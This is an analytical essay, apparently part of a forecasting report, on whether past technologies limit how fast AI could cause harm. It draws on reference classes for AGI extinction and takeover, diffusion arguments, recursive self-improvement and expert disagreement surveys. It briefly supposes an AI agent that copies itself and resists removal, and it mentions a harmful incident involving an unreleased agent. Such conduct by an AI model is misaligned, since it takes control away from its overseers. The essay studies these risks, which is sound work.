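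| Technology | Existing infrastructure? | Who has to adopt it? | Does harm need wide use? | Acts without step-by-step direction? | Speeds up its own development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Little; operators had to build masts | Individuals, once there is a network | Mostly, though a few phones may help an armed group | No | Hardly |
| Mobile money | Yes: phones and airtime sellers | Individuals and shopkeepers | Probably, for debts | No | No |
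| Electricity | No; it needed power stations, cables and appliances | Households and firms, which had to rearrange their factories | Mostly | No | Slightly, by powering laboratories and workshops |
| Nuclear weapons | Partly: heavy industry, but not bomb plants | One government | No | No | No |
| AI | Largely: the internet, phones and computers, though developers also need data centres | Individuals for chatbots, organisations for many business uses | Yes for mass layoffs, no for a cyberattack | Increasingly | To some extent, since developers use it in their research |

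AI doesn't match any other row. As a chatbot that people use on their own phones, it looks most like mobile money. As a cause of mass layoffs, it looks more like electricity, because employers have to reorganise work before they can do without workers. An AI-assisted cyberattack, like the bomb, needs few users, but the attacker would not have to build an industry first. A forecaster should therefore choose past cases to fit a particular harm rather than AI in general.

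The answers to the last two questions are much the same for the four older technologies but different for AI. Software that acts without step-by-step direction has precedents outside the table, such as the Slammer worm and the automated traders in the flash crash. These are better guides than the phone to how an attack by AI agents might unfold. But the worm could only follow its code, including any mistakes in it, whereas an agent can notice that one approach has failed and try another.

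The computer is probably the closest precedent for a technology that speeds up its own development, since engineers have long used computers to design better ones. The personal computer still took about 20 years to reach most American homes, so a technology can speed up its own development a little and still spread slowly. No past case shows what would happen if this effect were much stronger.

The table can't show how much each feature matters, because five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers and four past technologies can cover at most four of them. The answers for AI also change, so a comparison that was fair when ChatGPT came out in 2022 may no longer be fair. ChatGPT only replied to messages then, but by 2026 OpenAI's agents were working for days with little supervision.

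### Reference classes for catastrophe

Some forecasters look well beyond technology for comparisons. In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimated the chance that such a system would cause human extinction, and the share of the resources now available to humans that it would come to control. He used six classes:

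- The arrival of a species much more intelligent than those already there
- Other threats that people say could cause extinction, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics
- Governments and corporations, which combine many minds and so are arguably more intelligent than any individual
- Past inventions
- AI systems so far
- Consumer products with serious defects

The table gives his estimates for the first fifty years, with his weighted average in brackets.

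| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | 0–67% (6.7%) | Almost 0–50% (6.0%) |
| Other extinction threats | 0–0.056% (0.005%) | No estimate |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | 4.7–50% (20%) |
| Past inventions | 0.6–6.3% (3.9%) | 1.3–17.8% (13.7%) |
| AI systems so far | 0–0.10% (0.07%) | 34.3–69.3% (30.5%) |
| Defective products | Almost 0–58.5% (2.3%) | No estimate |

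The figures within a column don't all measure the same thing. The 58.5 percent for defective products is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years, which is a very loose stand-in for extinction. For past inventions, the last column gives the chance that an invention transforms the world, not a share of resources. The 30.5 percent average for control by AI systems also looks wrong, because it is below the bottom of its own range, and a weighted average of figures within a range can't fall outside it.

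Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough. He gives the most weight to the class of intelligent species, then to other extinction threats, and far less to the remaining classes. He considers current AI systems the least informative about extinction, because they had killed too few people for any of the statistical distributions he tried to fit the data. He expected to revise the collection, but his summary figures had not changed as of late 2025, so they do not account for recent incidents such as the one at Hugging Face.

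Across the classes, the estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with an average of about 0.03 to 4 percent. For control of resources, the range is 5 to 60 percent and the average is 16 to 26 percent. Freitas-Groff was surprised that the estimates for control were so much higher than those for extinction. No invention has wiped out humanity, but several have transformed the world, and both humans and their governments have taken over a large share of the resources around them. Control in his sense needn't be harmful, since people might gain from letting AI run much of the economy.

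Freitas-Groff's two estimates of the chance of extinction, 0.03 and 4 percent, use the same data and weights, and differ more than a hundredfold only because he averages them differently. Suppose one class suggests a 10 percent chance of extinction and another suggests 0.001 percent. The ordinary average is about 5 percent. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is 0.1 percent. An ordinary average mostly reflects the highest estimate, while a geometric mean gives a very low estimate much more influence. Freitas-Groff applies the geometric mean to odds instead of probabilities, but for chances this small the result is nearly the same.

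The choice of which species to include matters just as much. About half of the world's species of very large animals died out after humans reached them, so if only humans count as highly intelligent, the estimate for this class is 50 percent. Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape whose arrival caused extinctions, so the average falls to 6.25 percent if all eight great ape species count, and to 0.11 percent if all 450 or so primate species do.

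### No extinctions in seven cases

The estimate for past inventions needs a formula, because the simple frequency is no help. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so the frequency is zero, but few people would conclude that the next such invention is certain to be safe. After x events in n cases, he estimates the chance of another as

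(x + 0.5) / (n + 1)

With no cases, the formula gives 0.5/1, or 50 percent. Statisticians call this starting point a Jeffreys prior and often use it when they have no other information. Each safe invention lowers the estimate. After seven inventions and no extinctions, it is 0.5/8, or about 6 percent. The formula also works when the event has happened before. If two of thirteen inventions had transformed the world, the chance for the next one would be 2.5/14, or about 18 percent.

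The result depends on how many past inventions seemed threatening, which is a matter of opinion. Freitas-Groff's highest estimate, 6.3 percent, corresponds to about seven inventions, and his lowest, 0.6 percent, to about 80. The result also depends on the prior. Another common formula, (x + 1)/(n + 2), gives about 11 percent (1/9) for seven inventions.

Seven safe inventions are weak evidence of low risk. If each had a 48 percent chance of ending humanity, there would still be about a 1 percent chance of surviving all seven (0.52 to the seventh power), so the record can't firmly rule out even a very high risk. Freitas-Groff nevertheless treats the 6 percent as closer to an upper bound, because the formula behind it ignores everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

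### Chances and speeds

All of these figures give the chance of disaster over a whole period. They don't show when in that period the risk falls, and the speed limit argument is about how soon harm can begin. A 4 percent chance over fifty years could mean a risk of about 0.08 percent every year, a 4 percent risk in the first year and none afterwards, or no risk at all for the first forty years.

Freitas-Groff also gives ten-year estimates, but comparing them with the fifty-year estimates doesn't show how soon harm follows an invention. For past inventions, the average estimated chance of extinction is 3.6 percent within ten years and 3.9 percent within fifty. No invention has caused extinction in either period, and when there are no extinctions, a smaller sample gives a higher estimate. The fifty-year estimate is probably higher because fewer inventions have existed for fifty years than for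 ten. The estimated chance of transformation falls from 15.0 percent within ten years to 13.7 percent within fifty. That is impossible for a single set of inventions, because any invention that transforms the world within ten years has also done so within fifty.

People who compare AI with a new intelligent species often expect it to act quickly because of what they believe about computers. In the historical case, humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the large animals, so at that pace a new species would cause hardly any extinctions in its first fifty years. Freitas-Groff gives this pace half the weight. He gives the other half to the idea that AI should be timed by its computations rather than the calendar, in which case it could do as much thinking within fifty years as humans had done by the time those animals died out.

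### A new species or an invention

The case for treating AI as a new species starts from what intelligence has done for humans. In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have "cleverer brains". The survival of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom argues that if machines surpassed people in general intelligence, our survival would depend on the machines in the same way.

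On this view, comparing AI to a tool leaves out what makes AI dangerous, because a tool has no goals of its own. Whatever an intelligent agent wants, it will usually do better if it survives and gains more resources, so it has a reason to compete with its neighbours even if it bears them no ill will. Freitas-Groff points out that this argument should also apply to animals, so we can test it against the history of species. He accepts that humans killed off other species through hunting and disease, and that AI might do neither. But he replies that both are examples of expanding without regard for neighbours, which AI could also do.

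Humans seem to have done more harm where they appeared suddenly. They wiped out 62 to 80 percent of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived from elsewhere, but only 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that AI might become very capable before society has time to adjust.

But intelligence doesn't always bring this kind of power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff also cites, notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. People also design AI systems, choosing how to train them and where to let them run, while gorillas had no such control over humans.

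That difference is central for those who treat AI as an invention that companies make, customers buy and governments regulate. Engineers can test a system before release and withdraw it if it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow deployment to keep AI's effects gradual. People have feared inventions before and learned to manage them, or at least survived them. Freitas-Groff prefers the species comparison but grants that superhuman AI perhaps most obviously belongs with past inventions.

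Some people on this side also argue that, because nobody has a superhuman AI to examine, nobody knows which narrow class it belongs to. They conclude that the safest choice is a broad class with many cases, such as technology as a whole. But a broad class is informative only if its members have something relevant in common. Technology includes hair clips, insulin pumps and nerve gas, and their average effect on human welfare is little help in predicting the effect of a new technology.

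Much of the dispute is about whether people will remain in control of AI. The history of inventions is the better guide if people keep directing AI systems, as they direct power stations, but the history of species becomes more relevant if the systems come to pursue goals of their own and nobody can easily stop them. We can't predict which will happen from either history, because that depends on how AI systems work and how well developers can control them. Both comparisons may also be right, but about different systems. A program that sorts emails is plainly a product, while an agent that can copy itself to other computers and resist removal would have something in common with an invasive species.

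Some evidence suggests that people disagree about AI for reasons of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared thousands of pairs of opposing views on whether AI could cause human extinction and traced each disagreement to its roots. Beliefs about causes made up 40.1 percent of the roots, against a base rate of 28.6 percent, and forecasts made up 25.7 percent, against a base rate of 10.7 percent. Plain facts made up a smaller share than their base rate. Two people may therefore agree on the history of technology and still disagree about which past cases are comparable to AI.

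### Objections to choosing a class

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that any theory of probability that advises people what to believe faces the reference class problem. The problem is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, since they have to say in which group they are counting. A theory that treats probability as a degree of confidence faces it too if it specifies which evidence should guide a person's confidence, because that also requires choosing a class. A theory that allows any consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem but gives no advice on what to believe about AI.

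Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional on something. An AI catastrophe would then have one probability given that AI is an invention and another given that it is a new species, rather than a single overall probability. This removes the contradiction between the two numbers, but he concedes that we still have to decide which to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts his conclusion and holds that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain our confidence.

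*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can make the problem of choosing comparable cases much smaller for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual prediction. An insurer with a million drivers can check its predictions for young drivers, city drivers and owners of old cars, and correct whichever are wrong. Superhuman AI would arrive only once, and by the time anyone could check the forecast, it would be too late to use it.

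Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, objects more to how people use reference classes than to the classes themselves. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he complains that people appeal to the outside view to end a discussion. They name a class, take their forecast from it, and treat any further argument about AI itself as a sign of bias.

Yudkowsky accepts that predicting from past cases can be reasonable for homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they usually finished such work, the students said one day before, which would have been the better prediction. Yudkowsky compares such cases to drawing balls from one barrel. The past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and probably have the same causes,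 so further argument adds little.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how much forecasts about AI can differ depending on which past cases are used for comparison. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had grouped the idea of a technological singularity (runaway progress driven by machine intelligence) with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by the commenter's count had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson had compared it with earlier jumps in the rate of growth. The human population doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and the industrial economy now doubles in about 15. Hanson extrapolated to a next phase in which the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky himself would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that people who expect things to carry on much as before will be badly wrong.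 He calls this exchange "reference class tennis" and prefers to reason about causes, even if the predictions are vague.

Hanson's example also shows that an outside view doesn't have to produce a cautious forecast. Comparing AI to phones and electricity suggests that it will take years or decades to change society, while comparing it to Hanson's earlier jumps in growth suggests that the economy will grow faster than ever before. But he has only a handful of jumps to go on, and they differ from each other at least as much as phones differ from electricity.

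Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought they disagreed about which concepts to trust. Growth rates are easy to observe and have a track record, while an argument about how an AI might improve itself needs a long chain of reasoning from concepts that nobody has tested in this way. His reply is fair, because people can also reason badly about causes, as Kahneman's curriculum team did.

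Yudkowsky's barrel suggests testing whether AI differs from the other four technologies in the first table more than they differ from one another. Phones, mobile money, electricity and nuclear weapons differ greatly in who adopts them and in how many users it takes for them to cause harm, so AI is not unusual in those respects. But none of the four acts without step-by-step direction or does much to speed up its own development, so AI does differ more in those two respects. The comparison is therefore reasonable for harms that depend on people adopting and using AI, and weak for harms that would come from AI acting alone or improving itself.

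Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thinks forecasters should stop using the term "outside view". He noticed people using it for reference class forecasting, extending a trend, deferring to experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. The experiments that made the outside view respectable tested only reference class forecasting, but the other methods get credit for the results. He doesn't object to most of these methods, but he wants people to say which one they are using. Others reply that the context usually makes this clear.

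His complaint applies to the claim that no technology has ever moved that fast. A forecaster who says this may just find rapid change hard to believe, or may have a list of technologies, with dates and a rule for choosing them, which other people can check.

The most damaging objection to comparing AI with past cases is that the method is circular. Critics in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay say that people first decide what they believe about AI and then look for a reference class that supports it. Someone who isn't worried picks electricity and someone who is picks *Homo sapiens*, so the resulting estimate only reflects what each already believed.

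In one of several replies to these objections, Freitas-Groff tells Yudkowsky that reference classes should start a discussion, not end it. This reply works for anyone who uses them that way, including a forecaster who holds the weak form of the speed limit argument, but it doesn't answer the objection to the strong form.

He also says that some reference classes are more plausible than others, so the players in reference class tennis aren't all equally right. This is true, but judging which classes are more plausible requires support from outside the classes. Intelligent species seem a better comparison than recalled cars because of our beliefs about what makes AI dangerous, and people disagree about those causal beliefs. He admits that the weights he gives the classes are partly intuitive.

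He also replies that the spread of estimates across many classes shows what range is reasonable. This is his least convincing reply, because the spread depends on which classes someone thought to include. Adding separate classes for comets, solar storms and volcanoes would lower the average without adding any information about AI. He guards against this by giving less weight to estimates that largely repeat each other, but nobody has a complete list of classes to sample fairly from.

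His best reply is that the exercise at least shows which comparisons a forecast has to rely on. Among his classes, only the effect of humans on large animals gives a chance of extinction around or above one half. Someone who thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone must either rely heavily on that case or have an argument about AI itself. They could still be right, but a critic can see which comparison or argument to examine, and the same is true for someone who puts the chance at one in a million.

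The method would also work for timing. People who say that large harm from AI must take decades are relying on technologies such as electricity, which required new networks and reorganised factories. Those who expect it within two or three years can cite mobile money for harms that depend on wide use, but they need a causal argument for harms from AI acting by itself. The two sides can then argue about a specific question, such as whether a company has to reorganise before its AI agents could do serious damage.

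## Whether past speeds limit how fast AI could cause harm

In Kenya, the mobile phone took about 17 years to reach majority use, but M-Pesa then took two or three, so the phone's speed was not an upper limit. The fourth premise of the speed limit argument, that past speeds limit how fast the next technology can go, holds only if something prevents that technology from beating the record. Otherwise, new records will occasionally occur by chance, and we can estimate how often.

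### The chance of a new record

Take a list of 15 past technologies, with the time each one needed to do its first large harm, and add one new technology. If we have no reason to expect any of the 16 to be the fastest, each has the same chance of being so. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. The new technology's chance of being the fastest is then 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. With n past cases, it is

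1 / (n + 1)

Someone could therefore accept the other three premises in full and still expect the supposed limit to fail about once in 16 tries.

With several new technologies, a new record becomes much more likely. If k new cases join n old ones, the chance that the fastest of them all is a new one is

k / (n + k)

With ten new technologies and 15 old ones, the chance is 10/25, or 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent when there are as many new technologies as old ones.

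AI could count as one new case or as many. Companies will release a long series of AI systems, and people will put them to different uses, each of which might do harm in its own way. But these systems will also resemble one another. If ten of them took exactly the same time to do harm, they would count as a single case, and the chance would drop back to 6 percent. A forecaster who is unsure how similar they are should pick a figure between 6 and 40 percent.

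The same reasoning applies to past technologies. The second technology on the list had a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, the third had a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on down to a 1 in 15 chance for the fifteenth. These chances add up to about 2.3. So someone who predicted, before each of the 14 later technologies, that it would not break the record should expect to have been wrong two or three times.

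How far a new technology might beat the record for the shortest time to large harm depends on how the speeds vary. Suppose every technology has the same constant chance each year of starting to do large harm. Then the chance that a new technology takes less than a fraction c of the record time is c/(n + c), where n is the number of past cases. With 15 past cases, it has about a 3 percent chance of taking less than half the record time and a 0.7 percent chance of taking less than a tenth. On these assumptions, beating the record narrowly would be unremarkable, but beating it by a wide margin would be surprising.

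The cases stop being exchangeable if later technologies tend to be faster. Comin and Mestieri estimated that adoption lags shrink by about 1 percent for each later year of invention. For technologies invented ten years apart, each lag would be about 10 percent shorter than the one before. If the time to large harm shrank in the same way, so that each technology typically took a fraction r of the time of its predecessor, the chance that one of the next k sets a record would be

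(1 − r^k) / (1 − r^(n + k))

The table gives the results for 15 past technologies.

| Typical time to large harm | Next technology sets a record | At least one of the next ten does |
|---|---|---|
| No trend | 6% | 40% |
| 10 percent shorter each time | 12% | 70% |
| 20 percent shorter each time | 21% | 90% |

Even a modest trend therefore makes it more likely than not that one of the next ten technologies will break the record. But Comin and Mestieri measured a trend in adoption, and nobody has shown that the onset of harm follows it.

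These figures also assume we know nothing else about the new technology. If AI differs from the past cases in ways that affect its speed, the chance could be much higher or lower. Defending the strong form of the argument requires showing what causes the delays and why the same causes must also delay harm from AI.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed account of what causes the delays. In their original essay, from April 2025, they call a transformation over decades the "median outcome" but give no probabilities. A median leaves a 50 percent chance of faster change, so their forecast fits the weak form of the speed limit argument much better than the strong form.

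Their causal chain has four stages: the invention of better models, innovation in products such as editors that write code, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by companies and governments. Narayanan illustrated these stages with programming in his talk to economists in the World Bank's *ABCDE 2025* (2025). In the last stage, if AI has made software very cheap to write, each firm might write its own instead of buying a standard product. Narayanan thinks a change that large would take decades.

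Products lag behind models partly because a product has to work nearly every time. Narayanan gives the example of an AI agent that could order food by itself but sent it to the wrong address. People put up with a voice assistant that plays the wrong song one time in ten, but they won't keep a shopping agent that wastes their money that often.

Developers may be able to fix such faults only by watching people use the product. Companies had convincing prototypes of self-driving cars two or three decades ago. They had to make the cars reliable enough to drive 100 miles, learn from those miles, and then do the same for 1,000 miles. Narayanan estimates that each tenfold increase takes a couple of years. At that rate, going from 100 miles to a million takes about eight years. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the original essay, contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess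 than any human after three hours of playing against itself. A chess program can play millions of games on a computer, without the testing in real traffic that a self-driving car needs.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals have good reason to want evidence from real patients before they rely on such a tool, and collecting that evidence takes time. Medical research has a similar limit, because nobody would let an AI run unsupervised experiments on thousands of people.

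People also change their habits slowly. Narayanan points out that, 25 years after Google launched, he and others still argue about facts they could look up in seconds. AI as Normal Technology reports that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it, "deployment is not diffusion"; a company can make a capability available without many people using it.

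### Electricity in factories

Their main precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 article. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to the machines. Owners had to place the machines where the belts could reach, often on several floors. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors used them to turn the same shafts, which brought little advantage.

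The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build on a single storey, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

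Productivity across manufacturing rose two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods written for the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

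The delay in factories was a delay in benefits. It is a reasonable guide to harms that depend on companies reorganising around AI, such as mass layoffs, but a poor guide to harms that don't. Overhead wires were already electrocuting people in New York in the late 1880s, when hardly any factories had electric motors. Those deaths were too few to be a large harm, but they show that a technology's dangers can arrive decades before most of its benefits.

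AI might also need less reorganisation than electric motors did. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI could adapt to how an office already works, whereas earlier technologies forced people to rearrange their jobs. New companies could start with AI and take customers from slower rivals, much as Uber took customers from taxi companies while ignoring taxi laws. But people would still have to learn where AI fails. Sarma and colleagues describe a Boston Consulting Group experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but much worse work on tasks beyond them.

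Economic statistics don't yet settle whether AI will change society slowly or transform it. Research on Danish workers found very little effect of AI on the labour market up to early 2024, which people who expect slow change can cite as support. But people who expect a transformation would also have predicted little early effect, because electricity had no measurable effect on productivity for decades before it transformed manufacturing.

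### Who has to adapt

Robin Hanson makes a more general argument in *Assimilated Futures*. He calls it backwards to worry that technology will change faster than society can adapt, because society's ability to adapt is one of the main limits on how fast people adopt new technologies. He quotes a 2012 essay by the writer Venkatesh Rao, who argues that successful products make radical changes feel ordinary. Airline passengers, for example, travel at 500 miles an hour but feel little that their ancestors couldn't have felt on a boat or a fast chariot. Products that require people to change too much tend to fail, so most of the products that survive are ones people can cope with.

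Rao himself doesn't think this protects us. He points to obesity, which suggests that food became abundant before we discovered that most of us can't cope with abundance. People can readily adopt something because it suits them at the time, and discover the harm only years later.

Commenters on Hanson's post add that the people who adopt a technology may not be the ones who have to adapt to it. A thief can use a new method of fraud before the police know how to stop it, and a government can use an atomic bomb before anyone has changed the norms of warfare. Some groups also adapt much faster than society as a whole. Hanson's argument is therefore weaker when the harm from a technology falls on others than when it falls on the people who chose to use it.

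Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point about attackers. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay, they separate their argument about jobs, which depends on slow diffusion, from their argument about misuse, which doesn't. An attacker has no need to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They don't claim that slow diffusion would delay an attack, so it is hard to cite their work in support of the strong form.

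Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about misuse because they think new tools can help defenders at least as much as attackers. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems they were testing, so software became more secure. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that for a brief period in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. For biological weapons, they would rely on controlling the later steps in making them, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

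If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society can limit the damage from misuse, but the damage may still come early. Slow diffusion could make the early period more dangerous, because defenders also have to adopt new tools. A criminal can try a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a budget, staff and approval before using the same model to check its own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that are poorly defended. They also estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, which leaves these institutions little time to prepare.

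The Hugging Face incident is harder to fit into their view that risks arise from deployment, because the model most responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never released. They could reply that running agents inside a company counts as deployment. But deployment in that sense can happen before there is any product or customer, so the slow stages of adoption would not delay the risk.

### If AI sped up its own development

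People who expect faster change reply that AI itself could shorten the delays. Their argument usually starts with AI research. If AI systems did much of the work of designing better AI systems, progress might speed up, and the better systems could then do more of the work. Writers on AI call this recursive self-improvement. They usually use "take-off" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

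How much AI could speed up research depends on the tasks it can't do. Suppose researchers do their tasks one after another, and AI can do a share f of the work s times as fast as people. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If it does 90 percent of the work at that speed, research goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90 percent instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast, because people would still do the remaining tenth at the old pace. Large gains therefore require AI to speed up nearly every part of research, including the wait for experiments to finish, which may be hard to shorten.

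Tom Davidson's 2023 model, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is an influential attempt to estimate how quickly AI could take over research from humans. Sarma and colleagues explain that the user chooses values for how well AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware becomes cheaper, and how much more efficient training becomes. The model then simulates the feedback between them. AI does some of the research, the research produces better AI, and that AI does more of the research. Under a wide range of assumptions, the transition from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that could fully replace human researchers takes a few years rather than decades.

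The model's main weakness is that its result depends heavily on how fast AI takes over research tasks and how many it can eventually do, both of which are very uncertain. When Sarma and colleagues wrote their review in early 2026, nobody had systematically replicated the model or tested it with assumptions chosen to challenge its result. It is probably most useful for showing which assumptions lead to a fast take-off, and so where people disagree.

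Some researchers expect the feedback to be weak. They think shortages of hardware, data or new ideas could keep superhuman AI a decade or more away even after AI can do all the research. Others expect years of progress within weeks or months. A middle position is called slow take-off, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines as the economy doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. Even that would be faster than any past growth, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas the industrial economy has been doubling about every 15 years.

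Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research wouldn't remove the later delays. If a technology needs five years of research and 20 years of diffusion before it does some harm, making the research ten times as fast would shorten the total only from 25 years to 20 and a half. This is a good reply for harms that depend on wide use. But if a harm needs five years of research and only six months of preparation by one attacker, the same speed-up shortens the total from five and a half years to one.

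A very capable AI might also speed up the later stages by working out how to fit into each organisation and learning on the job. Sarma and colleagues list this among the reasons to expect rapid diffusion. AI could not easily remove every delay, since patients in a drug trial take time to recover and legislators take time to agree. But a company that chose to hand its work over to AI could remove many of its internal delays.

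Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, treats recursive self-improvement as a central point of disagreement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay barely mentions it. They answer in their newsletter that developers are nowhere close to achieving it, and that it would not produce superintelligence anyway because improving an AI's design can't remove obstacles outside the AI. But they grant in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone does achieve it, so evidence about AI research matters even on their own view.

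The two sides also disagree about how far AI could exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in tasks such as forecasting elections, trained people using simple tools are already close to the best possible performance, because so much depends on chance. Alexander replies that human brains evolved on the African savanna, where forecasting elections was no use, so it would be odd if people had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology.

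This part of the dispute may matter less for speed than it seems. *Lab vs. Life* points out that AI with human-level ability could still think much faster than people, and many copies of it could run at once. It takes an example from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress that Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo helped to write. In the scenario, large numbers of AIs work as researchers. They watch training experiments closely and stop the unpromising ones early to free computers for better ones, which takes attention and numbers more than genius.

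### Evidence from AI research

One way to judge how close AI is to doing its own research is to measure how long a task it can complete. METR measures tasks by the time they take skilled people, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that progress may have sped up since. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Going from eight-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, or from a day of a person's work to a week, would take about 16 months at the older rate and about seven at the newer one. A system that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work, so reaching 40-hour tasks by this measure would not mean it could replace a researcher.

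METR's measurements also count against Narayanan's prediction, in a July 2025 talk, that the unusual period of rapid progress had already ended. Models had by then learned from most of the text on the internet, and he expected further improvement to depend on slower learning from use, as it had with self-driving cars. He may still be right about medicine or law, but in software, developers can often check a model's work automatically, so they can train it without waiting for customers to use it. Much of AI research consists of writing and testing software, so the delay from learning by use may be shortest in the field that matters most for self-improvement.

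Software is only part of research, however. In 2024 tests, AI agents outperformed human experts on short research engineering tasks, but the humans improved more when given extra time. Interviews with AI researchers that year found that AI was automating some of the time-consuming engineering but leaving much of the rest to people. The systems in both studies are now two years old, and METR's trend suggests that current agents can work productively for much longer.

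People's own reports are an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the 19 percent figure is probably out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed. AI companies also have commercial reasons to emphasise how much AI contributes to their research, and they keep most of the relevant records private.

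To detect a feedback loop, outsiders would need to know both how much of the research AI does and whether better systems are arriving faster as a result. Even accurate figures on AI's share of the work would not be enough to show that progress is accelerating. Sarma and colleagues note that new advances may become harder to find, in which case companies would need more automation just to maintain their current pace.

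Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI that can complete several-week software projects by itself, and AI doing more than half of AI research. A company could reach either point internally before releasing the systems involved, so forecasters who track only adoption might not find out until later.

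## How forecasters have used the assumption of slow change

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people to work out why they disagreed about the risk of catastrophe from AI. They agreed that AI will probably overtake humans at most mental work this century, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that the participants disagreed partly because they assumed different things about how fast the world changes.

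### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics were two subject experts and nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. The organisers wanted participants who disagreed strongly, so the results don't show what forecasters or experts think in general.

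Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The discussions contributed little to even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI. Only one cited a base rate, after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared.

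The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause their disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what humans had done to less intelligent species.

The sceptics and the concerned group hardly disagreed about whether AI would become capable. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, with three of them answering "never", and the concerned group's was 2045.

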